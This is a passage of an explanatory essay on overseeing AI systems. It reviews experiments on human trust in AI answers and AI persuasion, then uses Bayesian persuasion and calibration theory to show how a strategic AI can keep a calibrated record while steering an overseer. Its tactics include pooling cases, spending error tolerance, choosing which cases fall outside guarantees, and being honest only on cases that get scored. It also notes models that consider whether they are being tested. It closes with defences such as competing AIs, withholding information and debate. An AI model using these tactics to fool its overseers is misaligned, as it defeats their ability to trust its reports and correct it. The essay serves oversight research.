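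The conversations raised the typical probability that participants gave to the correct answer from 52% to 75%. Participants got 71% of their final answers right, but they would have got 75% right by copying the model's direct answers.

Participants were more sceptical of the model's answers when they were wrong, but not sceptical enough. When its direct answer was right, their odds on that answer rose by a factor of about 4.5, which would take someone from 50% to 82%. When it was wrong, the odds still rose by a factor of 2.2, enough to go from 50% to 69%. Of the 192 questions the model got wrong, participants answered only 72 correctly. In 20 of those cases, the model supported the correct answer during the conversation, so the participant didn't need to overrule it. In 40 others, participants caught the model in contradictions or pieced the answer together by questioning it in different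 ways. Recchia and colleagues warn that these methods would not work against a model whose errors were consistent.

Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They moved less towards the model's choice and were more accurate when it was wrong, but were no more accurate overall. An overseer who worries mainly about rare, serious errors might still prefer this approach.

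In the second study, which gave people more time and better resources, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on similar subjects. They gave one probability at the start, another after reading GPT-4's answer, and a third after about 20 minutes of online research. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time, and the participants' final accuracy was 73% or 74%, depending on whether they had also received its suggestions for what to check. Their research made them more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones. This is discouraging, because a conscientious overseer would also look things up independently.

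Both models are now old, and the participants were not experts in the subjects. An overseer who knows things that the AI doesn't should do better. Recchia and colleagues describe a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, covering 106 experiments, which found that combining people with AI beat either alone when the people were the better performers. When the AI was better, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone. As AI systems improve, more oversight will involve an AI that performs better than the overseer.

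### When the model is trying to persuade

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) told models to persuade people, an instruction the models in those earlier studies did not have. Across three experiments, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom each talked with one of 19 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The researchers also rated the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims the models made, using an AI fact-checker whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals.

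They then estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive model, training and instructions:

| | Average condition | Most persuasive combination |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in points | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Shift among people who disagreed at first | 15.2 | 26.5 |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

The models persuaded mainly by supplying a lot of information. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. The most persuasive approach also produced more errors. When instructed to rely on facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. Between a third and two-fifths of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained a month later.

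The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims rather than the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. The large number of claims somewhat helps an overseer, because each one is a chance to find an error. In a typical conversation under the most persuasive combination, an overseer who checked five claims at random would have a better than four in five chance of finding at least one error.

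*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) also found that models changed voters' views mainly through relevant facts and evidence, some of which were wrong. In all three countries studied, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. A persuasive AI's accuracy may therefore depend on which side it argues, and a good record on one side is weak evidence of accuracy on the other.

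Other experiments suggest that models can influence people's actions as well as their stated opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on whether people signed real petitions. In the four experiments of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), models outperformed expert human persuaders.

People who haven't come to discuss a topic are harder to persuade. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. For some of them, it covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. After eight weeks, this had moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for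 a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert chatbot had few chances to argue, and 40% of the people it targeted never had a conversation in which basic income came up.

An overseer, by contrast, asks the AI about the very question they have to decide. In a smaller experiment from the same study that is closer to this situation, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For some participants, the chatbot had hidden instructions to present social media favourably. The hidden instructions moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. So a hidden slant is much more likely to work when the user raises the subject.

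Participants may have had good reasons for these shifts. Most political opinions have no outcome to check them against, so the experiments cannot show whether participants' judgements became more accurate. They do show that a model can change people's opinions greatly while a substantial share of its claims are false.

### Conversation calibration in people

No published study appears to have tested conversation calibration in people. Recchia and colleagues collected probabilities from participants, but their models gave only answers and arguments. Nobody checked whether participants' probabilities matched outcomes after each kind of report from the AI.

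The closest experiment is in *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, where people recruited online worked on picture puzzles with an AI. In each round, the person proposed a set of possible answers and the AI replied with its own set. An algorithm adjusted the AI's sets based on past outcomes. It kept both the rate of undermining good judgements and the rate of failing to correct bad ones near their targets. Making the targets stricter or looser changed people's accuracy predictably. But the algorithm calibrates only the AI's sets and requires nothing of the person, so the experiment does not show whether people can become conversation calibrated.

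A direct test would need many cases per person. If the AI's reports and the person's replies each fell into three ranges, each round would have nine combinations to check. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trained volunteers made 2,200 assessments each. Spread evenly, that would give about 240 cases per combination, enough to estimate a proportion for each combination to within about six percentage points. The questions would have to be quick, because at the $17.50 per question that Recchia and colleagues paid their freelancers, a single participant would cost $38,500.

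## What a strategic AI can do within the rules

The persuasive models in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments made many false claims, some of which a careful overseer could have caught. An AI can also steer an overseer with reports that no record of outcomes would contradict. A strategic AI chooses its reports to influence the overseer's decision, not to state its beliefs. Its motive may come from its developer rather than from the AI itself. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical model that generally prefers better treatments but also favours drugs made by its sponsor.

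### Persuasion with honest evidence

Economists call the theory of such situations Bayesian persuasion. In the main example of Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), a prosecutor wants a judge to convict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full result.

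Without an investigation the judge would acquit everyone, and after a perfect one she would convict the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, that makes 30 guilty and 30 innocent. The judge gives each of these 60 an exactly 50% chance of being guilty and convicts them all, although she knows the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

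She gains nothing from it. If she acquitted everybody, she would be right 70 times out of 100. Now she correctly convicts 30 people and correctly acquits 40, so she is still right 70 times.

Bayes' rule limits the prosecutor only by requiring the judge's posteriors to average out to her prior. Here she puts the probability of guilt at 50% in 60% of cases and at 0% in the other 40%, which averages to 30%. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that for any distribution of posteriors that meets this condition, some investigation will produce it. Under the prosecutor's best investigation, the judge is certain of innocence when she acquits and thinks guilt and innocence equally likely when she convicts. If she were any more confident when she convicts, he could change the investigation to get more innocent people convicted.

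The prosecutor in this model can't hide or alter a result once he has it. If he could, he would announce "guilty" every time and the judge would stop listening. Collina and colleagues suggest that AI developers make a similar commitment when they fix a model's weights and deploy it, because the fixed weights determine how the model will respond in any conversation. But the judge also knows how the investigation works, while an overseer can't work out an AI's reporting policy from its weights.

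### A track record in place of a commitment

*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) shows that a record of outcomes can make a strategic expert just as credible. In each period, an expert who knows the true probability of an event announces a forecast, a decision-maker acts, and both see the outcome. The decision-maker has no prior and knows nothing about the expert's strategy. He takes the forecasts at face value as long as the record is calibrated to within a tolerance that shrinks over time. When it isn't, he stops following them, and the expert incurs a penalty large enough to deter frequent failures.

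In one of their examples, the chance of rain is 80% after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. An honest forecaster announces those two numbers. A second forecaster announces 60% on a group of days, two-thirds of which have an 80% chance of rain and one-third a 20% chance, and 40% on a group with those proportions reversed. This forecaster is calibrated too, because it rains on 60% of the days in the first group and 40% in the second. A third forecaster, who announces 100% and 0%, fails the test once enough of the days given 100% turn out dry.

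A calibrated expert can therefore blur what they know but can't exaggerate it. The expert blurs by pooling cases with different honest forecasts and announcing the pool's average for all of them. This is called a mean-preserving contraction, because it draws the forecasts closer together without changing their overall average. Jain and Perchet prove that, if the source of cases is statistically stable, every calibrated strategy amounts to such pooling in the long run, and that the expert can pass the test with any pooling that uses finitely many forecasts.

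The prosecutor's investigation pools cases in the same way. So in Jain and Perchet's main theorem, the expert's best long-run average payoff equals what a persuader able to make a binding commitment would get.

An expert's goals determine which cases it pools. Jain and Perchet describe a financial platform that gains when its users spend longer on the site. The market has a 95% chance of staying as it was the day before, so honest forecasts would be 95% and 5%. In one version of the example, the platform does best by announcing 85% and 15%, because users who are less certain stay to look for more information. To produce these forecasts, it fills each pool so that one case in nine comes from the opposite group.

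### Sixty good proposals and forty bad ones

Suppose an AI can tell good proposals from bad ones, and an overseer must accept or reject each one. Of 100 proposals, 60 are good. Accepting a good proposal is worth 1 to the overseer, accepting a bad one is worth −3, and rejecting either is worth 0. The overseer therefore accepts a proposal if it is at least 75% likely to be good. The AI's goal is to get as many proposals accepted as possible.

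The AI reports 75% for all 60 good proposals and 20 of the bad ones, and 0% for the other 20 bad ones. Since 60 of the 80 proposals rated 75% are good, the reports are perfectly calibrated. The overseer has no evidence of their own, so they adopt each number and the two agree at once.

| What the AI reports | Good ones accepted | Bad ones accepted | Average squared error | Overseer's total payoff |
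|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% for everything | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 75% for 80 proposals, 0% for 20 | 60 | 20 | 0.15 | 0 |
| The truth | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

(If the overseer insisted on more than 75%, the AI could pool 19 bad proposals instead of 20.)

Both parties are conversation calibrated, as the daily protocol requires, and the overseer's estimates have become more accurate. But the overseer is no better off than if they had rejected everything. Most of the fall in error (0.072 out of 0.09) comes from the 20 proposals reported at 0%, which the overseer would have rejected anyway. For the other 80, the report raises the overseer's estimate only to the point where accepting and rejecting are equally good.

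The share of proposals that the AI can get accepted is the prior divided by the threshold, here 0.6 / 0.75 = 80%. For the prosecutor it is 0.3 / 0.5 = 60%. If 80 of the 100 proposals were good, the overseer would accept all 100 without advice. An AI that knew which 20 were bad would then do best to report 80% for every one, which is also perfectly calibrated.

The theorems that connect agreement with accuracy don't help here. The evidence trivially meets the condition of Frongillo and colleagues, because the overseer has no evidence that could combine with the AI's. If both had reported honestly, agreement would have meant that both knew the truth. *Collaborative Prediction* has a stronger requirement, that each party predict as well as its own evidence allows. This would rule out the AI's strategy, because the AI could tell the good proposals from the bad within its 75% group. But the overseer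 would need to see the AI's evidence to check that requirement.

The overseer also can't detect the strategy from the record. An honest AI whose only test passes every good proposal and half of the bad ones would also report 75% for 80 proposals and 0% for 20, and its record would look exactly the same. A strategic AI could therefore avoid lying altogether by choosing, like the prosecutor, to run that test and no better one. It would then believe the 75% it reported, so even a perfect lie detector would detect nothing.

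According to Jain and Perchet, someone who follows calibrated forecasts has no regret, meaning that no other fixed response to a given forecast would have done better on average. The overseer has no regret in this sense, because rejecting all 80 proposals rated at 75% would also have been worth 0. But regret compares the overseer only with people who treat all 80 proposals alike, and the overseer could have gained the missing 60 points only by telling the good proposals from the bad.

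### When the overseer has evidence too

An overseer with evidence of their own can do worse by trusting a calibrated AI than by ignoring it. Suppose they have a test that passes every good proposal and catches three-quarters of the bad ones. Using only this test, they would accept 60 good proposals and 10 bad ones, for a payoff of 30. If they skip the test and trust the AI because of its good record, their payoff falls to 0.

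The sensible course is to use both the AI's ratings and the test. Of the 80 proposals that the AI rates at 75%, the test would pass 60 good ones and 5 bad ones, giving the overseer a payoff of 45. But the AI gets only 65 acceptances. If it knows about the test, it can get 70 by reporting 60% for every proposal. The overseer must then rely on the test alone, and the payoff falls back to 30.

An overseer who correctly combines the AI's reports with their own evidence can't do worse on average than with that evidence alone. But the reports may add nothing, even when the AI has the answer. The arrangement also becomes less useful as the AI's abilities outgrow the overseer's, because the overseer's own test will catch fewer of the faults.

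### How much useful information gets through

In these examples, the overseer learns nothing of practical value from the AI. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) examines how far this holds when the overseer must answer a list of yes-or-no questions and wants to get as many right as possible. A single AI knows all the answers and wants the overseer to say "yes" as often as possible. As in the prosecutor's case, both the overseer and the AI know the prior and the AI's policy.

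Suppose an overseer must judge ten software components, each with a 40% chance of being safe. Without advice, the overseer calls all ten unsafe and is right about six on average. If the components are independent, the AI can use the prosecutor's strategy on each one. The overseer then calls an average of eight components safe but is still right about only six on average.

If the components are linked, for example because they share code, a message about one also changes the overseer's beliefs about others. The AI may then be unable to keep every belief exactly at the point of indifference, in which case some useful information gets through. Yachbes and Tardos bound how much gets through by adding the two parties' scores. A safe component adds at most 2 to the total, one point for each party, and an unsafe component at most 1. If four components are safe on average, the total averages at most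 14.

The AI can always secure a fair part of that total by drawing a second, random list of which components are safe. It shows the overseer this list and the true one in random order, without revealing which is which. The overseer gives each list a 50% chance of being true, and so may as well call a component safe if either list does. This happens for 64% of components, so the AI gets 6.4 on average. Its best policy must do at least as well, which leaves the overseer at most 7.6 right answers out of ten.

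In general, the overseer's score can rise at most halfway from what they would get alone to a perfect score, so it can never be more than 1.5 times what they would get alone. Yachbes and Tardos also found a case with six questions in which the score rises by a factor of 39/31, or about 1.26, so the best possible general limit is between 1.26 and 1.5. The limit is much tighter when the questions are nearly independent. If every combination of safe and unsafe components is at least 90% as likely as it would be under independence, the overseer in the example can't average more than 6.8.

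These are upper limits on what the overseer gains from an AI that pursues its own goal as well as it can. A milder conflict of interest won't necessarily help the overseer. Kamenica and Gentzkow found that bringing the two parties' preferences closer together can reduce how much the sender reveals.

### Different priors give the AI more room

When a decision has no track record, the overseer has to interpret the AI's evidence using their own prior. *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) shows that a difference in priors gives the sender (here, the AI) opportunities that don't exist when priors are shared. The paper's main condition is that the action of the receiver (the overseer) depends only on the expected value of some quantity.

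For example, suppose the overseer sends a new program a share of the company's traffic equal to the share of requests they expect it to handle correctly. The AI wants the program to get as much traffic as possible. If the two had the same prior, no test could help the AI on average, because the possible rises and falls in the overseer's expectation would cancel out on average. Now suppose their priors are as follows.

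| Requests the program handles correctly | AI's prior | Overseer's prior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 20% |
| Half | 10% | 20% |
| All | 40% | 60% |

The overseer expects the program to handle 70% of requests, and the AI expects 45%. The AI expects that a test revealing everything would reduce the traffic. But it can run a test that shows only whether the program handles exactly half. If the program does, the overseer's expectation falls to 50%. If it doesn't, the overseer's odds of "none" to "all" are 20:60, and the expectation rises to 75%. The AI considers the second result 90% likely, so it expects the overseer's final estimate to average 72.5%.

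The AI reports the result truthfully, whichever it is, but by choosing which question to answer, it still expects to move the overseer's opinion further from its own. Alonso and Câmara prove that, under their conditions, the sender can benefit from some such choice for almost every pair of priors. Their earlier working paper, *Persuading skeptics and reaffirming believers* (2014), also analyzes a sender who doesn't know the receiver's prior.

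Different priors prevent agreement, and they also give the AI a reason to select evidence in cases where selection would be pointless under a shared prior.

### Calibration without knowledge

The AI in the 60/40 example knew which proposals were good, but an AI can pass a calibration test without knowing anything about them. Foster and Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) treats forecasting as a game against Nature, which picks the sequence of outcomes. A forecaster who follows a fixed rule loses, because Nature can make every forecast badly wrong by making it rain whenever the rule gives a chance below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. But a forecaster who chooses partly at random can bring the forecasts as close as desired to the observed frequencies, whatever Nature does. The running tallies that Collina and colleagues use to convert a model also rely on past outcomes rather than knowledge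 of the new case.

Calibration therefore can't distinguish experts from people who only keep careful records of past forecasts and outcomes. Foster and Hart, in *Calibeating* (2023), recommend testing forecasters by their average squared error instead, which is the sum of a calibration error and a second part that measures how well the forecaster sorts cases into groups with similar outcomes.

The total error does separate the three policies in the 60/40 example, at 0.24, 0.15 and 0. But an overseer who sees 0.15 doesn't know whether the AI could have done better, because 0.15 might be the lowest error anyone can reach on a hard question.

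Jain and Perchet compare what informed and uninformed experts can gain. In the 60/40 example, an AI that knew only the overall share of good proposals would report 60% for every proposal and get none accepted, while a fully informed AI would get 80 accepted. An AI can therefore earn the overseer's trust without knowing which proposals are good, but it needs such knowledge to exploit that trust. Greater capability never reduces what an AI can gain from a calibration test, because a well-informed AI can always imitate a less informed one.

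### What a small tolerance is worth to the AI

Any real test has to tolerate some error, because even honest forecasts differ from observed frequencies by chance. In *Persuasive Calibration*, Feng and Tang (2025) work out how a strategic predictor would use up that tolerated error when people take its predictions at face value. They measure error as the average gap between each prediction and the event's true frequency when that prediction is made, weighted by how often the prediction occurs.

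With an allowance of three percentage points, the AI in the 60/40 example can report 75% for the 60 good proposals and 24 of the bad ones. Only 71.4% of these 84 are good, a gap of 3.6 points on 84% of all reports. The overseer's payoff is 60 − 72 = −12, so rejecting everything would have been better. With an allowance of 15 points, the AI could report 75% for all 100 proposals, and the overseer would lose 60.

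Feng and Tang show that when the predictor's payoff depends only on what people do with the prediction, its best strategy is to make high predictions too high, low ones too low, and those in the middle exact. Either distortion may be absent, as in the example, where only the high reports are inflated. An overseer can't take this pattern as a sign of bad intent because, as Feng and Tang point out, researchers have found much the same pattern in ordinary neural networks.

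An overseer who keeps their own record can correct this distortion. They would learn to read the AI's "75%" as 71.4% and reject all 84 proposals. But they would need the outcomes of about 600 proposals reported at "75%" to distinguish 71.4% from 75% with reasonable confidence. And an AI that anticipates the correction will pool 20 bad proposals instead of 24, which only returns the overseer to the 60/40 example.

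### Which cases fall outside the guarantee

Neither Aaronson's theorem nor the calibration protocol controls which cases make up the fraction δ where agreement may fail. When both parties are honest, those cases depend on the evidence and on chance, but a strategic AI may be able to choose them.

Suppose an overseer handles 100 programs. A fault would cost $1,000 in 99 of them and $10 million in the last, which runs the company's payments. A guarantee with δ = 0.01 allows one exception, whichever program it falls on. Suppose that exception leads to a fault. If it falls on a program at random, the expected loss is about $101,000. If the AI picks the program and has a reason to pick the worst one, the loss is $10 million.

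Calibration has a similar gap. Suppose an AI has honestly rated 1,000 programs 95% likely to be safe, and 950 of them proved safe. If it then gives the same rating to a program it knows is unsafe, the share of safe programs falls from 95% to 94.9%, and no test could distinguish that drop from bad luck.

Jain and Perchet's theorem doesn't rule this out, because their test constrains only long-run averages, and the effect of any finite number of false reports on such an average shrinks to zero. The expert in their model gains little from these reports because its payoff is also a long-run average. An AI that cares more about one program than about the next thousand has different incentives, and the theorem doesn't limit what it might do in that one case.

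### From scored cases to unscored ones

A decision-maker may keep relying on an expert's good record after the expert stops behaving in the way that earned it. Jain and Perchet consider a decision-maker who responds to each kind of forecast with whatever action has worked best after that forecast so far. In every period the chance of an event is either 20% or 80%. The expert honestly labels these periods "low" and "high" for the first half of the game, then swaps the labels for the second half.

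The decision-maker reacts slowly because the record he uses still includes the honest half. He doesn't change his action until the share of events after "low" climbs from 20% to above 25%, and by the end it has reached only 50%. The expert's average payoff over the whole game is 28/11 (about 2.55), compared with a maximum of 2 under the calibration test. The decision-maker's average payoff falls from 6.4 in the first half to 3.6 in the second.

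An overseer who gave more weight to recent cases would notice the swap sooner, but only if outcomes kept coming in. In many oversight tasks they don't, so the overseer has to assume that the AI reports the same way on unscored cases as it did on scored ones.

Even with an honest AI, it matters whether scored cases resemble unscored ones. With a strategic AI, it also matters whether the AI can tell them apart. Suppose a false report gives the AI a payoff of 1 if nobody learns the outcome and −9 if somebody does and scores the report. The AI gains by misreporting only when it thinks the chance of being scored is below 10%. If it thought the chance was higher than that in every case, it would have no reason to misreport, so its suspicion would protect the overseer. The overseer is at risk when the AI can confidently recognise cases that nobody will score.

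Current models do consider that they might be being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an evaluation in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of cases. This doesn't show that the model can tell tests from real use, because it might have the same thought just as often in its ordinary work.

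Whether the thought changes what a model does matters more, but there is little evidence on this. A forum post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines Anthropic's own audit of the same model. In 43% of the audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal states linked an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

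An AI that advises an overseer may not need to detect tests, because it can often tell from the question whether anyone will learn the answer. It could always be honest about whether a code change will break the company's other programs, be strategic about whether a ten-year research plan is sound, and still have an excellent record.

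## Arrangements that do not presume an honest AI

If an AI is honest only when someone will learn the answer, its record doesn't show how it will behave when no one will, which is when its honesty matters most. The overseer can instead change the arrangement so that the AI gains nothing from a false report, or so that a false report does limited damage. Economists and computer scientists have worked out several ways of doing this, each of which relies on an assumption about something other than the AI's honesty.

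### Several AIs with different aims

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina and colleagues consider a user who can consult several AIs, none of which shares her goals. In their medical example, each AI favours the drugs of the company that sponsors it. If every relevant company sponsors an AI, these preferences cancel out, because when one company makes a sale, another loses it. The AIs' average goal is then to treat the patient well.

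The general condition compares how much each AI values an action a in a state y, written uᵢ(a, y), with how much the user values it, u(a, y). There must be weights wᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and every state:

| w₁u₁(a, y) + … + wₖuₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y) | ≤ ε

In words, some weighted average of the AIs' goals must match the user's to within ε. Nobody has to know the weights.

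A courtroom example shows why this helps. A judge scores 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and two-thirds of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor scores 2 for convicting a guilty defendant, 1 for convicting an innocent one and 0 for an acquittal. The defence attorney scores 2 when an innocent defendant goes free, 1 when a guilty one does and 0 for a conviction. Both advocates know whether the defendant is guilty, and their scores always add up to the judge's.

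Suppose each advocate plans as if the other didn't exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict everybody anyway. The defence attorney says "innocent" for all the innocent defendants and half the guilty ones. The judge then thinks each of these defendants is 50% likely to be guilty and acquits them all, since she resolves ties in the defendant's favour. She is right two-thirds of the time, the same as without any advice, so hearing both sides isn't enough by itself.

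But these plans don't last once the advocates know about each other. The prosecutor can reveal that a few of the defendants are innocent. Each remaining defendant whom the defence calls innocent is then just over 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts them all, and the prosecutor's average score rises from 2/3 to almost 5/3. The defence attorney then scores almost nothing and would do better by revealing everything.

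By revealing everything, the prosecutor can guarantee an average payoff of 4/3 and the defence attorney can guarantee 2/3, which add up to 2. Whenever the judge makes mistakes, their average payoffs add up to less than 2, so at least one of them would gain by revealing everything. They can therefore settle only on strategies that lead the judge to the right verdict every time.

The proof generalises this pressure. In a Nash equilibrium, no AI would gain by changing its policy alone, even to the policy that serves the user best, so the weighted average of the AIs' payoffs wouldn't rise with that switch either. That average is within ε of the user's own payoff, so the switch can't improve her payoff by more than 2ε. After the switch she would do at least as well as with a perfectly aligned AI, so her equilibrium payoff is already within 2ε of that level.

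This version requires that a perfectly aligned AI could lead the user to the best action, so that it makes no difference which AI switches. Collina and colleagues remove the requirement by having the user evaluate all the AIs beforehand and then consult only the one that serves her best. The 2ε guarantee then holds in every equilibrium, whatever evidence the parties have. A company does something similar when it tries several AI systems and contracts with one.

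In another version, the user reports her beliefs honestly and chooses between actions with some randomness. The guarantee relies on Aaronson's conversation and on evidence with diminishing returns. It is also extremely loose, and with two actions its formula requires more than 10²² rounds to keep the losses from randomness and from imperfect agreement to about 0.1 each.

The experiments mostly test the condition. GPT-4.1-mini rated 1,000 ethical scenarios, using one prompt to represent the user and 100 rewordings of it to represent imperfectly aligned AIs. The best weighted average of the 100 AIs' ratings had a mean squared error 52% lower than the best single AI's. For film ratings by real viewers, the reduction was 71%, although a simple average did worse than the best single AI. Collina and colleagues also computed equilibria for small games with up to six AIs. The user never got less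 than the theorem guarantees, and in most cases adding a second AI helped her considerably.

These errors are averages, whereas ε is the largest mismatch over all actions and states. A mixture of AIs could match an overseer's values on almost every program but fail to match them on the one that handles payments. Collina and colleagues point out that the proof needs a match only on outcomes that could arise in equilibrium or under the best possible advice. This condition is weaker, but an overseer would have trouble identifying those outcomes.

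A bias that all the AIs share is more serious. Suppose every AI wants to maximize the number of accepted proposals, as in the example with 60 good proposals and 40 bad ones. Accepting a good proposal is worth 4 more to the overseer than accepting a bad one, but the two are worth the same to each AI, so no choice of weights brings ε below 2. The theorem then guarantees the overseer only 0.6 − 4 = −3.4 per proposal, which is worse than the 0 from rejecting everything. If all the AIs rate the same 80 proposals at 75%, none of them gains by revealing more, and the overseer does no better with ten AIs than with one.

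If developers all aim at the user's goals and miss independently, the errors average out as the number of AIs grows. For two actions and two states, the formula in the paper gives 254 AIs for a 95% chance that ε is at most 0.1, far more than the number of companies that train leading models. Companies that use similar data and reward similar behaviour will presumably make similar mistakes, and adding more AIs would not remove them.

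Collusion is a separate danger that the theorem doesn't cover, because a Nash equilibrium only rules out gains for an AI that changes its strategy alone. When the condition holds exactly, the user's payoff is a weighted average of the AIs' payoffs, so a deal that improved every AI's payoff would improve hers too. The prosecutor and the defence attorney therefore can't both gain at the judge's expense. This protection disappears if one AI can reward another in ways the payoffs leave out, or if the same company controls both. The judge would then face a single persuader, and could do as badly as the overseer with one strategic AI.

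The model also assumes that everyone knows the prior, and that the user knows each AI's policy and draws the right conclusions from what the AI tells her. Real AIs may not reach an equilibrium, either. Yachbes and Tardos cite earlier work showing that, with several persuaders, even working out one persuader's best policy is computationally intractable in general. AIs that took turns improving their offers did reach equilibria in the small games, but those games had only a handful of states and actions.

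### Telling the AI less

An overseer with only one AI can limit what the AI knows about each case. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, study this with a user who decides which patients get a medical treatment. The treatment is worth 1 to a patient who needs it and −1 to a patient who doesn't. The user knows what share of patients need it and chooses which further patient attributes to reveal to the AI. The AI then reports how those attributes relate to the need for treatment, and the user treats every group in which at least half the patients seem to need it.

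Suppose 40% of patients need the treatment, and the user reveals an attribute that 40% of patients have. At best, these are exactly the patients who need treatment, the AI reports this, and the average payoff is 0.4. A hostile AI could instead report that nobody with the attribute needs treatment and that two-thirds of the others do. This fits the known total, since two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the user can't detect the lie. She treats the 60% without the attribute, none of whom need it, and the average payoff is −0.6.

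She can do better by revealing an attribute that just under 20% of patients have. To get the remaining patients treated, the AI would have to report that at least half of them need treatment. She knows this is false, because it would mean that more than 40% of all patients need it. A hostile AI can therefore cause harm only within the small group.

| What the user reveals | Payoff at best | Payoff at worst | Best choice if the chance of a hostile AI is |
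|---|---|---|---|
| An attribute that 40% have | 0.4 | −0.6 | Below 1/3 |
| An attribute that just under 20% have | 0.2 | −0.2 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Above 1/2 |

When fewer than a third of patients need treatment, the middle option is never the best choice. The user should then reveal an attribute as common as the need for treatment if the AI is more likely to be aligned than hostile, and reveal nothing otherwise.

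The overseer can rely on the AI a little further if she knows how informative an attribute could be. The best attributes to reveal are those that might prove a patient needs treatment but could never prove a patient doesn't. Even a hostile AI must then direct the treatment to patients with some chance of needing it. If 25% of patients need treatment, such attributes are worth revealing as long as the chance that the AI is hostile is below two-thirds.

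The calculation doesn't require the user and the AI to share a prior, but it does require reliable figures for how often treatment works in each known group. An overseer has such figures for ordinary web applications but not for a kind of program that nobody has run before. Fudenberg and Liang also consider only a single decision and an AI that is either wholly aligned with the user or wholly opposed. But the limit on harm in the worst case also holds for an AI with milder aims, since it can't do more harm than one that is trying to do as much as possible.

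Withholding information has a drawback when the parties' evidence matters only in combination, as in the port example. The overseer could often avoid the dilemma by asking for the AI's evidence, confirming it and comparing it with their own.

### Debate between two AIs

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AIs argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, each trying only to win. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large code change. One AI writes the code, and a second AI, the critic, claims that a certain function returns a wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes one step, a call to a software library. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company runs a different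 version. The judge only has to look up the version, not read the rest of the code.

The original paper proved that a judge with little computing power can settle very hard problems through debate. But the proof assumed that both debaters have unlimited computing power. A debater without it may know that an argument is wrong but be unable to point to the error.

The product of two enormous primes illustrates the obfuscated arguments problem. Both debaters can quickly verify that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a quick way to find its factors. The dishonest debater calls it prime, divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which, so they have to challenge one at random and will probably lose. The problem also arose, unplanned, in earlier experiments.

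In 2024, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras avoided the problem with doubly-efficient debate, in which the debaters must write out the whole argument in steps a human could judge. An honest debater can then win with realistic computing power. But the AI that wrote the code would have to document how and why every piece works, and debate was attractive because it made this unnecessary.

Prover-estimator debate still gets to a single small claim in a few steps, but it changes what the honest side has to do. One AI, the prover, gives an answer and breaks its argument into claims. The other, the estimator, only assigns probabilities to the claims and doesn't have to find the false one. For the ten ranges, it can say that each claim is 90% likely to be true and that one is certainly false. The prover can earn a reward only by saying whether one of these probabilities is too high or too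 low. It can't do this reliably, because it doesn't know where the factor is either.

The prover then picks one claim and breaks it into smaller claims, and the estimator gives a probability for each. At each level, the prover bets on whether the estimator's earlier probability was higher or lower than the new probabilities imply. At the last level, a human's verdict on one small claim replaces the estimator's probabilities. The rewards grow from level to level, so an honest prover that eventually exposes a wrong probability wins more than it lost at earlier levels.

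The guarantee for an honest prover depends on how stable its argument is. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each supporting claim changes with probability at most ε. If two-thirds of studies support a drug, the conclusion that most do has a ρ of 4, however many studies there are. If a conclusion requires ten claims to all be true, ρ is 10, because making one randomly chosen claim false changes each claim with probability 10% but always overturns the conclusion.

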